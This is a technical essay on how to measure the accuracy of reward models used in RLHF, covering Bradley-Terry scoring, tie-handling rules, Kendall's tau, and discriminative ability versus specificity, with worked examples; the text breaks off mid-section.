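# Measuring the accuracy of reward models against differences in utility

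## What a reward model is compared with

A reward model is a learned function that scores a language model's responses. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y), which stands in for a human reader's judgment of the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models towards qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as being helpful or clear. A computer program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem but not whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone, and human readers are too slow to grade every response that a model writes during training.

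Evaluating a reward model means comparing its scores with some standard. The natural standard is the true quality of the responses, but nobody observes that, which causes most of the difficulty in evaluating reward models.

### How human choices become a score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how reward models are usually built. Developers take an existing language model and attach a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into one number. They then collect comparisons, in which a labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The labeller doesn't give scores, so the training procedure has to infer them from the choices.

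The standard bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from match results. For two responses a and b to the same prompt,

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the two rewards are equal, the model predicts an even split. A reward gap of 1 in favour of a predicts that judges choose a about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

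loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is about 0.13 for a pair that the reward model ranks correctly with a gap of 2, and about 2.13 for a pair that it ranks incorrectly with the same gap.

The formula assumes that each response has a definite quality that drives people's choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call it a latent reward, and Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call it the ground truth reward. The plainer word is utility, written u(x, y). Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, list what must be true for utility to produce Bradley-Terry choices. Every response must have a fixed utility. Each labeller must perceive that utility plus a personal bias, and pick the response with the higher total. The difference between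 the two biases must follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. If the difference is normally distributed instead, the result is the Thurstone model, which is closely related to Bradley-Terry.

Whether a single score per response can describe people's choices is an empirical question. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that an exact Bradley-Terry score exists if and only if the log odds of the choices sum to zero around every cycle, such as a over b, b over c, and c over a. If judges choose a over b 73% of the time and b over c 73% of the time, they must choose a over c 88% of the time for an exact score to exist. If they do so only 60% of the time, no assignment of scores fits exactly, though training will still return one. Meeting the condition does not guarantee quality, because a steady habit of favouring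 familiar formats or short answers can also meet it, and the fitted score will include that habit.

### What the score is for

Reward models have two main uses. The simpler one is best-of-N selection: sample N responses to a prompt, score them all, keep the highest. In an example from Lambert, four responses to one prompt receive rewards of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the procedure returns the first. The language model itself does not change. (In a close relative, rejection sampling, developers go on to fine-tune the model on the winners.)

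The other use is training the language model, which the literature calls a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for anything that maps situations to actions. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them. A policy-gradient algorithm then raises or lowers the probability of each response. The direction and size of the change depend on the response's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt. With the four rewards above, the average is 0.425, so the advantages are +0.275, −0.125, +0.075 and −0.225. The policy becomes more likely to write the first and third responses and less likely to write the others. Algorithms differ in how they estimate the average. As Lambert explains, one common variant averages the other samples for the same prompt, while PPO, the algorithm used in much early RLHF work, trains a separate network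 to predict it.

Training usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The policy π maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the starting model, KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of drift. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among the kinds of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The penalty is less common than it was: many developers who train models on problems with checkable answers switch it off entirely, according to Lambert.

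This objective has a known optimum, and its form is useful for what follows. For two responses to the same prompt, the formula that Rafailov and colleagues derive implies

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β).

With β = 0.5, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the initial ratio of a's probability to b's by about 7.4. A gap of 2 multiplies it by about 55.

### Why only differences within a prompt count

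Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), has almost no effect, even if the constant differs between prompts. The training loss contains only r(chosen) − r(rejected), so c(x) cancels. Best-of-N picks the same response because every candidate's score shifts by the same amount. The advantages don't change because the prompt's average score also shifts by c(x). The optimum above depends only on r(a) − r(b). Rafailov and colleagues accordingly treat two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt as equivalent, and prove that they imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

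When an algorithm subtracts an average taken over many prompts at once, the constant remains in individual updates as noise. It doesn't change the expected update, because subtracting a quantity that depends only on the prompt never does.

A reward of 3.1 therefore means nothing by itself, and more data of the usual kind can't give it a meaning. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that comparisons determine utilities only up to a shift, and only among items connected by a chain of comparisons. Labellers normally compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices don't show how utility levels for one prompt relate to those for another. For this reason, the right comparison is between the reward difference r(x, a) − r(x, b) and the utility difference u(x, a) − u(x, b).

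The exceptions arise when someone compares scores across prompts. Lambert's example has five prompts with four responses each, and a developer might keep the five highest-scoring responses overall as training data. The fifth prompt's responses, with rewards of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, all miss the selection. Adding 0.3 to each of these rewards would bring two of the responses into the selection and push out two others, without changing the ranking within any prompt.

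*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much this matters by using six reward models to select the top-scoring 30% of a pool of responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selection was then repeated after subtracting from each score the reward model's average for that prompt, estimated on separate responses. Every within-prompt ranking stayed the same, yet the average helpfulness of the selected set fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. So the level of a prompt's scores can carry information about helpfulness, even though the Bradley-Terry loss does not train it to. A loss that fits human ratings directly does constrain the level, because it penalises any difference between score and rating. The level has no effect on best-of-N or policy-gradient training, so an evaluator with those uses in mind can ignore it.

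### Which is better, and by how much

The sign of a utility difference shows which response is better (ordinal information), and its size shows by how much (cardinal information). Which of these a reward model needs to get right depends on how it is used.

Best-of-N selection depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks responses. Sun and colleagues argue that, because any strictly increasing transformation of utility leads to the same selection, a reward model only has to preserve the order, which is easier than predicting preference probabilities accurately. This argument holds for selection but not for policy-gradient training as described above. Suppose three responses have utilities 0, 2 and 10, and a reward model scores them 0, 8 and 10. The order is the same, so best-of-three returns the same winner. But the advantages are −4, −2 and +6 under utility, and −6, +2 and +4 under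 the reward model. Training on the reward model therefore makes the middle response more likely, whereas training on utility would make it less likely. The optimum of the penalised objective also depends on the size of the reward gap, which appears inside an exponential.

Most training data record only which response labellers preferred. Labellers often say how strong their preference is, or rate each response from 1 to 5, but Lambert reports that the most common practice is to reduce this to "chosen" and "rejected". For Llama 2, Meta used the strength of preference by adding a term to the training loss that required a wider reward gap where labellers saw a bigger difference. Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 because its gains had diminished as the models grew.

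Reward models still pick up some cardinal information, because the Bradley-Terry model infers a larger reward gap from a more lopsided vote. But the gap measures how consistently judges prefer one response, which can differ from how much better that response is. Nearly everyone prefers a letter without a spelling mistake to the same letter with one, so the formula assigns the pair a large gap, though the mistake may hardly matter. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that the standard model fixes the scale of its rewards only by assuming the same amount of noise in every comparison. If the noise varies, preference data no longer determine the scale. Large gaps are also hard to estimate, because moving a predicted preference from 99% to 99.9% widens the gap from 4.6 to 6.9, and telling those two percentages apart takes a great many votes.

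### Whether two responses can be equally good

So far utility could be any kind of number. Which kind one assumes turns out to change the measure.

One option is to let utility vary continuously. Sun and colleagues do this in a worked case where the utilities of a policy's responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution. Two independent draws from a continuous distribution are equal with probability zero, so one response in every pair is better, and an evaluator only has to check whether the reward model scores it higher. The assumption suits the Bradley-Terry model, which has no outcome for a tie and in which votes approach an even split as the difference in utility shrinks to zero. It also fits the main appeal of learned rewards over pass-or-fail checks, which is that they can credit partial progress, good style, or the difference between a good answer and a great one.

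*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that the responses to a prompt fall into a finite number of classes, and that all members of a class are equally good. It argues that the levels are countable because people can perceive only so fine a difference between responses, and bounded because there is a best possible and a worst possible class. Its example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The singles champions, Simona Halep and Novak Djokovic, and four doubles champions are all equally correct answers. A list of these six names and two wrong ones contains 28 pairs, of which 16 are ties. For tied pairs, an evaluator can also check whether the reward model gives both responses the same score.

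The Wimbledon case is hard to dispute, but for open-ended writing the argument from perception is weaker than it looks. A reader may be unable to tell a from b, or b from c, and still see that a is better than c. So the inability to tell responses apart does not sort them into classes. It is equally consistent with a continuous utility that readers perceive imprecisely.

Label data do not settle whether responses fall into classes of equal utility or along a continuum. HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, contains 8,677 pairs, and by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's count, the labellers recorded no preference in 1,911 of them (22%), which is too many ties to ignore. But among the 6,667 pairs with a preference that they kept for training, 1,052 had identical helpfulness ratings, so an equal rating does not always mean that people were indifferent, though the preference may also have rested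 on something other than helpfulness. It seems safest to assume that the answer depends on the kind of prompt, with classes for questions that have a set of correct answers, something closer to a continuum for essays, and a mixture that nobody has yet described for much else.

An evaluator therefore has several choices to make before computing anything. The first is the formula, and the common default is to count the pairs on which the reward difference and the utility difference have the same sign. The evaluator must also decide how to treat ties, including how close two rewards must be to count as equal, and whether to penalize confusing a superb response with a dreadful one more than confusing two of similar quality. All of this requires utility labels, which come from people and are quite noisy. Finally, the evaluator must choose how to check the resulting score against policies that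 developers have trained or selected with the reward model, since even a carefully defined score is of little use if it doesn't predict the quality of those policies.

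## Counting sign agreement over response pairs

The default measure of a reward model, its agreement with utility about which response in a pair is better, is called accuracy. For a prompt x and a distribution D over pairs of responses, Razin and colleagues define it as

accuracy = E_{(a, b) ~ D} 1[ sign(r(x, a) − r(x, b)) = sign(u(x, a) − u(x, b)) ].

Here 1[·] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The sign function returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. A pair therefore counts as correct if both differences favour a, both favour b, or both are zero. To score a set of prompts, Razin and colleagues average the accuracies of the individual prompts, so each prompt has equal weight regardless of how many pairs it has.

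Few benchmarks compute exactly this measure. As Viswanathan and colleagues point out, evaluators typically assume that one response in each pair is better. Utilities then never tie, so evaluators only have to decide how to handle tied rewards, which they do in different ways.

### Tied rewards when one response is better

Rewards tie more often when the reward model scores more coarsely. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested nine reward models that score generated videos instead of text. PickScore and VideoReward each produced about 15,000 distinct scores for the benchmark's 15,047 clips and rarely tied. LiFT produced only ten distinct scores, gave 40% of the clips the same one, and tied on 61% of pairs. Language models that grade responses one at a time also tie often. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), such a judge gave both responses the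 same score in 67% of pairs.

Strict counting treats a tie, where both responses get the same reward, as an error. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) give a tie half a point, the average score from choosing between the responses by coin toss. Li and colleagues report that published benchmarks usually drop tied pairs from the count.

The way ties are counted can change how reward models rank. Li and colleagues' benchmark has 8,000 pairs in which one clip is worse by construction, for instance because its segments are in the wrong order. VisionReward gives both clips the same score in 21% of these pairs. Under strict counting, which gives no credit for ties, it scored 58.0% and ranked seventh of nine reward models. With ties dropped, it scored 71.3% and ranked second. Half credit for ties would give it about 68.5%, close to the scores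 of five other models. LiFT's score rose from 19.5% under strict counting to 50.7% with ties dropped.

Li and colleagues count ties as wrong because a tie gives no ordering for a difference that people can see. That is reasonable for a benchmark about perception, but it treats ties and reversals alike. LiFT ties most pairs and does no better than chance on the rest, yet a reader who sees its score of 19.5% will think it usually prefers the worse clip. Giving ties half credit separates them from reversals, which matters when the reward model is used. If the model ties two responses, best-of-two still returns the better one half the time, but if it reverses them, best-of-two never does. In policy-gradient training, a tie doesn't push the policy toward either response, whereas a reversal pushes it toward the worse one.

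Dropping ties is the riskiest of the three rules, because a reward model can raise its measured accuracy by tying on hard pairs. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) demonstrated a version of this with automatic metrics for machine translation, which score translations much as a reward model scores responses. The standard procedure computed a correlation with human scores for each source sentence, then averaged the correlations. If a metric gave all translations of a sentence the same score, the correlation was undefined and the sentence was left out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues sorted the scores of Metric-X, one of the two best metrics in a 2022 competition, into a handful of equal-width buckets. Its average correlation rose by a large margin because the coarser scores created ties that removed the hard sentences from the average.

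Changing how a model judges responses can often remove the ties themselves. *IRPM* (2026) trains language models to write a critique of a response and then score it. Averaging eight sampled scores per response cut the tie rate of its largest model from 8.2% to 0.47%, while accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 77.2% to 81.4%. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good*, asking the judge to compare two responses directly instead of marking each one cut its tie rate to 3.9%. Direct comparison was 78.5% accurate on the 3,662 pairs where the judge's separate marks had tied but the reference standard preferred one response, so the judge could distinguish many responses that its marks were too coarse to separate.

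### A worked example

The Wimbledon prompt shows that the rules can give very different results. Viswanathan and colleagues scored its eight answers with ArmoRM, a public reward model, and reported the rewards to three decimals.

| Answer | Correct? | ArmoRM reward |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | 0.084 |
| Simona Halep | yes | 0.074 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | 0.042 |
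| Jack Sock | no | 0.035 |
| Robert Farah | yes | 0.032 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | 0.031 |
| Martina Hingis | no | 0.031 |

Six right answers and two wrong ones make 12 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. Four right answers score higher than Sock, while Farah and Cabal score lower. Five right answers score higher than Hingis, and Cabal ties with it. That makes nine correct pairs, two reversals and one tie. Strict accuracy is 9/12 = 75%, half credit for the tie gives 9.5/12 = 79%, and dropping the tie gives 9/11 = 82%. The tie is probably due to rounding. With more decimals, one of the two scores would be higher, and all three rules would give the same accuracy, either 75% or 83%.

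The definition with the three-valued sign also covers the other 16 pairs, in which both answers are right or both are wrong. A reward model is correct on these only if it gives the two answers exactly the same score. ArmoRM never does, so its accuracy over all 28 pairs is 9/28 = 32%.

The gap between 75% and 32% comes entirely from the added pairs, because the lower figure is the average of 75% on 12 pairs and 0% on 16. It is less clear whether the 0% is a serious fault. Djokovic outscores Hingis by 0.053, which does look like a fault, because he outscores Cabal by the same amount even though Cabal is a right answer and Hingis is a wrong one. But Farah outscores Cabal by only 0.001, and the exact-equality test treats that pair the same way as Djokovic and Hingis.

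It helps to see what some artificial reward models would score on the same prompt.

| Rule | ArmoRM | Random scores, no ties | Same score for every answer | Every right answer above every wrong one, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 75% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Half credit | 79% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Ties dropped | 82% | 50% | undefined | 100% |
| Three-valued | 32% | 21% | 57% | 43% |

Under the three-valued rule, a function that gives every answer the same score has an accuracy of 57%. The function is useless for selection and training, yet it scores higher than ArmoRM and even a reward model that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Three-valued accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the pairs tie in utility, which is a good reason to report accuracy separately for pairs that differ in utility (discriminative ability) and pairs that tie (specificity).

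### More than two responses

Some benchmarks ask the reward model to find the one good response among several. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, mostly use four responses per prompt, one of them correct, and count the prompt as a success only if the correct response gets the highest reward. Random scores succeed 25% of the time, since each of the four is equally likely to come out on top. (The chance level is not 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 12.5%, because the three comparisons share the correct response. If its random score happens to beat one rival, it is probably high and likely to beat the others too.)

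Scores from the two formats are therefore not comparable. A score of 70% is 40% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy when there are two responses, and 60% of the way when there are four. There is also no fixed conversion between the formats. If a reward model ranks the correct response above a given wrong one in 80% of pairs, it makes an average of 0.6 errors per four-response prompt. Its score on the four-way test could be anywhere from 40%, if every error falls on a separate prompt, to 80%, if the errors cluster three to a prompt.

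Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs of responses. Malik and colleagues designed the new material to be harder, but part of the drop probably comes from the format, since adding wrong responses to a prompt cannot raise the score. They see the lower chance level as an advantage because it leaves more room between guessing and a perfect score.

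The part of RewardBench 2 that covers prompts with several right answers uses an even stricter test. Its accuracy component requires every right answer to outscore every wrong one. ArmoRM would fail this test on the Wimbledon prompt because it puts only nine of the 12 pairs in the right order.

The chance level changes again when a judge compares two responses directly instead of scoring each. *Open Rubric System* (2026) runs every comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses, and calls conflicting verdicts a tie. On RewardBench 2, the judge wins a prompt if the correct response beats all the wrong ones, loses it if the correct response loses to any of them, and ties otherwise. A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would pick the correct response over a given wrong one a quarter of the time, and over all three on only one prompt in 64, so a win rate of 25% is far better than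 guessing.

### What the score depends on

Rewards affect accuracy only through their order within each prompt. Replacing every ArmoRM score with its logarithm, its cube or its rank among the eight changes none of the counts above. The transformation can differ from prompt to prompt, so the constant c(x) that preference training leaves undetermined has no effect. The transformation must be strictly increasing, which excludes rounding, because rounding can turn a win into a tie.

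Sun and colleagues argue that sign agreement suits selection, which needs only the order of the responses. But accuracy ignores the size of both the reward gap and the utility difference. For example, ArmoRM scores Djokovic 0.053 above Hingis and Farah 0.001 above her, and each counts as one correct pair.

Both responses in a pair must also answer the same prompt. Deutsch and colleagues describe evaluations that pool all translations of all source sentences and compare every translation with every other. For a reward model, such pooling would make the reward differences depend on c(x) again.

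Even within one prompt, the result depends heavily on which pairs the evaluator draws. ArmoRM ranks all four pairs correctly when the singles champions are compared with the two wrong answers, but only one of four when Cabal and Farah, the men's doubles champions, are compared with them. Its accuracy on this prompt would therefore be close to 100% if the policy's correct answers were nearly all singles champions, and about 25% if they were nearly all men's doubles champions.

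Larger experiments show the same dependence. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the accuracy of direct comparisons rose from 66.3% on pairs with a small difference in quality to 94.1% on pairs with a large one. A benchmark builder could report either figure, or anything in between, by choosing the mix of pairs. Li and colleagues varied the difference directly by generating degraded clips with either 16 or 8 processing steps, compared with 50 for the original, while keeping the prompt and random seed fixed. Eight of the nine reward models gained between 7.4 and 14.2 points when the degradation was stronger. VideoReward also overtook a model that had scored higher on the milder version, so an evaluator can't assume that easier pairs raise every score by the same amount.

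Razin and colleagues conclude from this dependence that benchmark accuracy can mislead. During policy training, a reward model scores only the responses that the current policy writes to the training prompts, whereas benchmarks usually contain other prompts and other models' responses. For best-of-N, the relevant prompts are those that users send. How much the choice of pairs matters for predicting a policy's quality is an empirical question, but an accuracy figure is incomplete without a description of its pairs.

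### ROC area and Kendall's tau

If utility has only two values, right and wrong, then half-credit accuracy over all right-wrong pairs equals the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure for medical tests and other classifiers. The curve plots the share of right answers with rewards above a threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold drops from above the highest reward to below the lowest.

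With the ArmoRM scores, four of the six right answers pass before any wrong one, so the curve first rises vertically to 4/6. Sock passes next and moves the curve right to 1/2, then Farah raises it to 5/6. Cabal and Hingis pass together, so the curve runs diagonally to the top right corner. The area is 1/2 × 4/6 for the left half plus 1/2 × 11/12 for the right half, or 19/24 (79%). This matches the earlier half-credit figure, since the diagonal counts the tie as half a point. The area doesn't depend on the numbers of right and wrong answers in the list, as long as the scores within each group have the same distribution. Three-valued accuracy does depend on them, because they determine how many pairs tie in utility.

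Kendall's tau can be used for utilities with any number of levels. It compares C, the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, with D, the number they put in opposite orders. Without ties, τ = (C − D)/(C + D) and accuracy is (1 + τ)/2, so a tau of 0 corresponds to 50% accuracy and a tau of 0.5 to 75%.

With ties, tau splits into variants that match the rules above. Let T be the number of pairs in which only the rewards tie. Deutsch and colleagues list the versions that the Workshop on Machine Translation has used in its yearly comparison of metrics, and three of them are accuracy in another form:

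| Years of use | Formula for tau | (1 + τ)/2 equals | ArmoRM on the Wimbledon prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | (C − D − T)/(C + D + T) | strict accuracy | τ = 0.50 |
| 2013 | (C − D)/(C + D) | accuracy with ties dropped | τ = 0.64 |
| 2014–2016 | (C − D)/(C + D + T) | half-credit accuracy | τ = 0.58 |

All three versions of tau leave out pairs that tie in utility, and Deutsch and colleagues give a small example of the errors this can hide. Six translations have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one pair out of 15 wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which wrongly ranks the four equal translations. The second metric gets a perfect 1.0 on all three versions of tau, while the first gets 0.78. On three-valued accuracy, however, the first gets 93% and the second 60%.

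Deutsch and colleagues recommend the three-valued count for this reason, and the case for it is strong in their field. Their human scores come from expert translators who mark individual errors, and 53% of the English–German pairs tied, mostly because neither translation contained an error, so leaving out ties would discard more than half of the pairs. But they also acknowledge that the three-valued count is unfair to metrics that produce finely graded scores. Metric-X gave tied scores to 0.7% of the English–German pairs, while a metric based on GPT-4 did so for 69.6%. Metric-X therefore had almost no chance of being counted correct on pairs that tied in the human scores, even when it gave two flawless translations very similar scores. Most reward models have the same disadvantage, because they also rarely give two responses exactly the same score.

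## Separating discriminative ability from specificity

In June 2026, Viswanathan and colleagues proposed replacing three-valued accuracy with two conditional probabilities, one for each kind of pair:

D = P(r(a) > r(b) | u(a) > u(b))

Spec = P(r(a) = r(b) | u(a) = u(b))

D is discriminative ability and Spec is specificity. Oversensitivity, the probability that two equally good responses get different rewards, is one minus specificity. In these strict versions, two rewards tie only if they are exactly equal, but the paper also defines both measures with a tolerance.

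### How accuracy splits in two

A pair counts as correct in three cases that never overlap, so accuracy is the sum of their probabilities:

accuracy = P(r(a) = r(b) and u(a) = u(b)) + P(r(a) > r(b) and u(a) > u(b)) + P(r(a) < r(b) and u(a) < u(b)).

The probability that two things both happen equals the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. The first term is therefore Spec · P(u(a) = u(b)), and the second is D · P(u(a) > u(b)). The third term is the second with the names a and b swapped. Since it doesn't matter which response goes by which name, the conditional probability in it is D again. Adding the last two terms gives

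accuracy = D · P(utilities differ) + Spec · P(utilities equal).

For ArmoRM on the Wimbledon prompt, this gives 75% × 12/28 + 0% × 16/28 = 32%, as before. If utility varies continuously, no pairs tie, so the second term disappears and accuracy equals D.

The formula holds for each prompt, but averaging its terms separately over prompts before combining them can give the wrong overall accuracy. Suppose a reward model never scores a pair as tied. On one prompt, 10% of the pairs differ in utility and D is 50%, and on another, 90% differ and D is 100%. The model's accuracies on the two prompts are 5% and 90%, which average 47.5%. Multiplying the average D (75%) by the average share of differing pairs (50%) gives 37.5%. Weighting each prompt's D by its share of differing pairs raises the combined D to 95%, and multiplying that by 50% gives the correct 47.5%.

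### The nine outcomes for a pair

Utility can favour a, b or neither, and so can the reward, which makes nine combinations. Deutsch and colleagues use a three-by-three table of this kind for translation metrics. The table below shows ArmoRM's Wimbledon results. It counts each of the 28 pairs twice, once in each order, so the entries add up to 56.

| | Reward of a higher | Rewards equal | Reward of a lower |
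|---|---|---|---|
| **Utility of a higher** | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| **Utilities equal** | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| **Utility of a lower** | 2 | 1 | 9 |

The bottom row repeats the top row in reverse. Each measure so far is a ratio of cells:

| Measure | Cells | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Three-valued accuracy | diagonal from top left to bottom right ÷ whole table | 18/56 = 32% |
| Discriminative ability (strict accuracy) | top left ÷ top row | 9/12 = 75% |
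| Half-credit accuracy | top left plus half of top middle ÷ top row | 9.5/12 = 79% |
| Accuracy with ties dropped | top left ÷ top left plus top right | 9/11 = 82% |
| Specificity | centre ÷ middle row | 0/32 = 0% |
| Precision of a preference | top left ÷ left column | 9/27 = 33% |

Deutsch and colleagues had already defined D and Spec in 2023, under the names "correct-rank recall" and "ties recall". They paired each with a precision, which divides by a column total instead of a row total. The last line of the table gives one of these precisions. When ArmoRM scores one answer above another, the first answer is better only a third of the time. In most of the other cases, the two are equally good.

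### Where the medical analogy breaks down

The word specificity comes from diagnostic testing. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, define sensitivity as the share of sick people who test positive and specificity as the share of healthy people who test negative. Their formula for accuracy has the same form as the one above:

accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence).

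A pair of responses corresponds to the patient, a difference in utility to the disease, and a difference in reward to a positive test result.

Specificity closely matches its counterpart in diagnostic testing, but D matches sensitivity only loosely, because a reward difference also has a direction. The true counterpart of sensitivity would be the probability that the rewards differ at all, given that the utilities do. ArmoRM would score 11/12 on that measure, and random scores without ties would get 100%. D counts only differences in the right direction, so a miss can be either a tie or a reversal. A reward model could get a D of 50% by choosing at random, or by tying on half the pairs and ranking the rest correctly.

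The difference between ties and reversals already matters for best-of-two, and it is greater in GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group of responses. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations set every advantage to zero when all the rewards in a group are equal, so the group contributes no reward signal. But in a group of two with unequal rewards, dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages the same size however small the gap, so a tiny reversal pushes the policy towards the worse response as strongly as a large one. The share of reversals is therefore worth reporting alongside D.

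### Perfect ranking with zero specificity

The central theoretical result of Viswanathan and colleagues is that a reward model can rank every unequal pair correctly and still be as oversensitive as possible. They assume that utility is a whole number and that, for a given prompt,

r(y) = s · u(y) + d + η(y), with |η(y)| < s/2.

Here s is the reward gap between neighbouring utility classes, d is a constant, and η is noise. The noise is a fixed function of the response, such as a bonus for famous names, so rescoring the same response won't average it out, and a policy can learn to exploit it.

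Take a pair with u(a) > u(b). Whole numbers that differ do so by at least 1, so

r(a) − r(b) = s · (u(a) − u(b)) + η(a) − η(b) ≥ s + η(a) − η(b).

Both noise terms are smaller than s/2 in size, so η(a) − η(b) is greater than −s, and the whole expression is greater than zero. The better response therefore always gets the higher reward, so D = 1.

When two responses have equal utility, u(a) = u(b), the utility terms cancel, which leaves r(a) − r(b) = η(a) − η(b). The rewards tie only if the two responses have the same noise. If noise varies continuously within a class (the paper's proof uses a uniform distribution), a tie has probability zero, so Spec = 0.

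For example, with s = 2 and d = 0, wrong answers (u = 0) score between −1 and 1, and right answers (u = 1) score between 1 and 3. Every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and no two right answers tie.

In the proof, perfect ranking follows from the bound on the noise, and zero specificity follows from the noise being continuous. The second result does not depend on the size of the noise, so noise a thousandth of the class gap would also bring specificity to zero. A reward model can therefore be "perfectly oversensitive" in this strict sense even if it gives equally good responses almost identical scores.

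A constant reward, by contrast, gives every answer the same score, so D = 0 and Spec = 1. A two-level reward can be perfect on both measures. In the example, if every reward above 1 becomes "high" and every other reward becomes "low", all right answers are high and all wrong answers are low, so D = 1 and Spec = 1. In general, the threshold is d + s/2, halfway between the average rewards of the two classes. A misplaced threshold lowers both measures. If the noise is uniform and the threshold is 2, the average reward of the right answers, then half of the right answers become low. D falls to 0.5, and two right answers get different scores half the time.

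No threshold perfectly separates ArmoRM's scores for right and wrong answers. A threshold of 0.04, chosen knowing which answers were right, puts four right answers on the high level and the other two right answers on the low level with both wrong ones. Of the 12 unequal pairs, this orders eight correctly, ties four and reverses none. It also ties eight of the 16 equal pairs.

| Rewards on the Wimbledon prompt | D | Spec | Average of the two | Three-valued accuracy |
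|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking, no ties | 100% | 0% | 50% | 43% |
| Constant | 0% | 100% | 50% | 57% |
| Two levels, right and wrong separated | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 75% | 0% | 38% | 32% |
| ArmoRM cut at 0.04 | 67% | 50% | 58% | 57% |

ArmoRM cut at 0.04 has the same accuracy as a constant, although only ArmoRM is useful. D and Spec distinguish the two. Their average, which Viswanathan and colleagues use as a summary score, doesn't distinguish a perfect ranking from a constant at zero tolerance, since both score 50%. The cut lowers D from 75% to 67%, but it also turns both reversals into ties, so best-of-two would return the right answer in 83% of unequal pairs instead of 79%.

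### More than two utility classes

A reward with one threshold has only two levels, so it can't give D = 1 when there are three classes. If responses from the three classes have u(a) > u(b) > u(c), perfect discrimination requires r(a) > r(b) > r(c), which takes three different rewards. If the classes are equally common and the threshold separates the lowest from the other two, every pair of a middle and a top response ties. D is then 67%, though specificity is still 100%.

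Viswanathan and colleagues prove their result for two classes and expect it to extend to more, which it does with more thresholds. Under their assumptions, the rewards of class k all lie between d + s(k − 1/2) and d + s(k + 1/2), and these ranges don't overlap. Subtracting d from a reward, dividing by s and rounding to the nearest whole number therefore gives u(y), so D and Spec are both 1 for any number of classes.

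This shows that a perfect discretisation exists but doesn't help much in finding one, because knowing where all the thresholds belong would mean knowing most of what there is to know about utility. The rounding needs s and d for every prompt, and d includes the prompt constant c(x), which preference training leaves undetermined.

### Testing the assumptions

Linearity is the least important of the theorem's assumptions. The argument needs only that the highest reward in each class lies below the lowest reward in the next, and that the thresholds fall in the gaps. The steps between classes can be uneven, and so can the noise. But perfect ranking means exactly this separation between classes, so the bound on the noise comes close to assuming D = 1. The theorem is best read as showing that good ranking doesn't guarantee specificity.

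Real reward models break the bound. ArmoRM gives the six right answers an average reward of 0.052 and the two wrong ones 0.033. Rewards within one class should therefore span less than the 0.019 gap, but those for the right answers span 0.053. Skywork V1, another public reward model that Viswanathan and colleagues tried on the prompt, gives the right answers Djokovic and Farah −1.3 and −19.3, and the wrong answer Sock −18.8. Equal noise in every class also looks doubtful because ArmoRM's rewards for the wrong answers span only 0.004, but two answers are too few to settle it. The paper acknowledges that constant noise is unlikely in practice.

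In an appendix, Viswanathan and colleagues replace the bounded noise with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, keeping two classes. Let ρ = s/σ, the class gap measured in standard deviations, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The original rewards then have D = Φ(ρ/√2) and Spec = 0. With a threshold halfway between the classes, D = Φ(ρ/2)² and Spec = 1 − 2Φ(ρ/2)Φ(−ρ/2). Some values:

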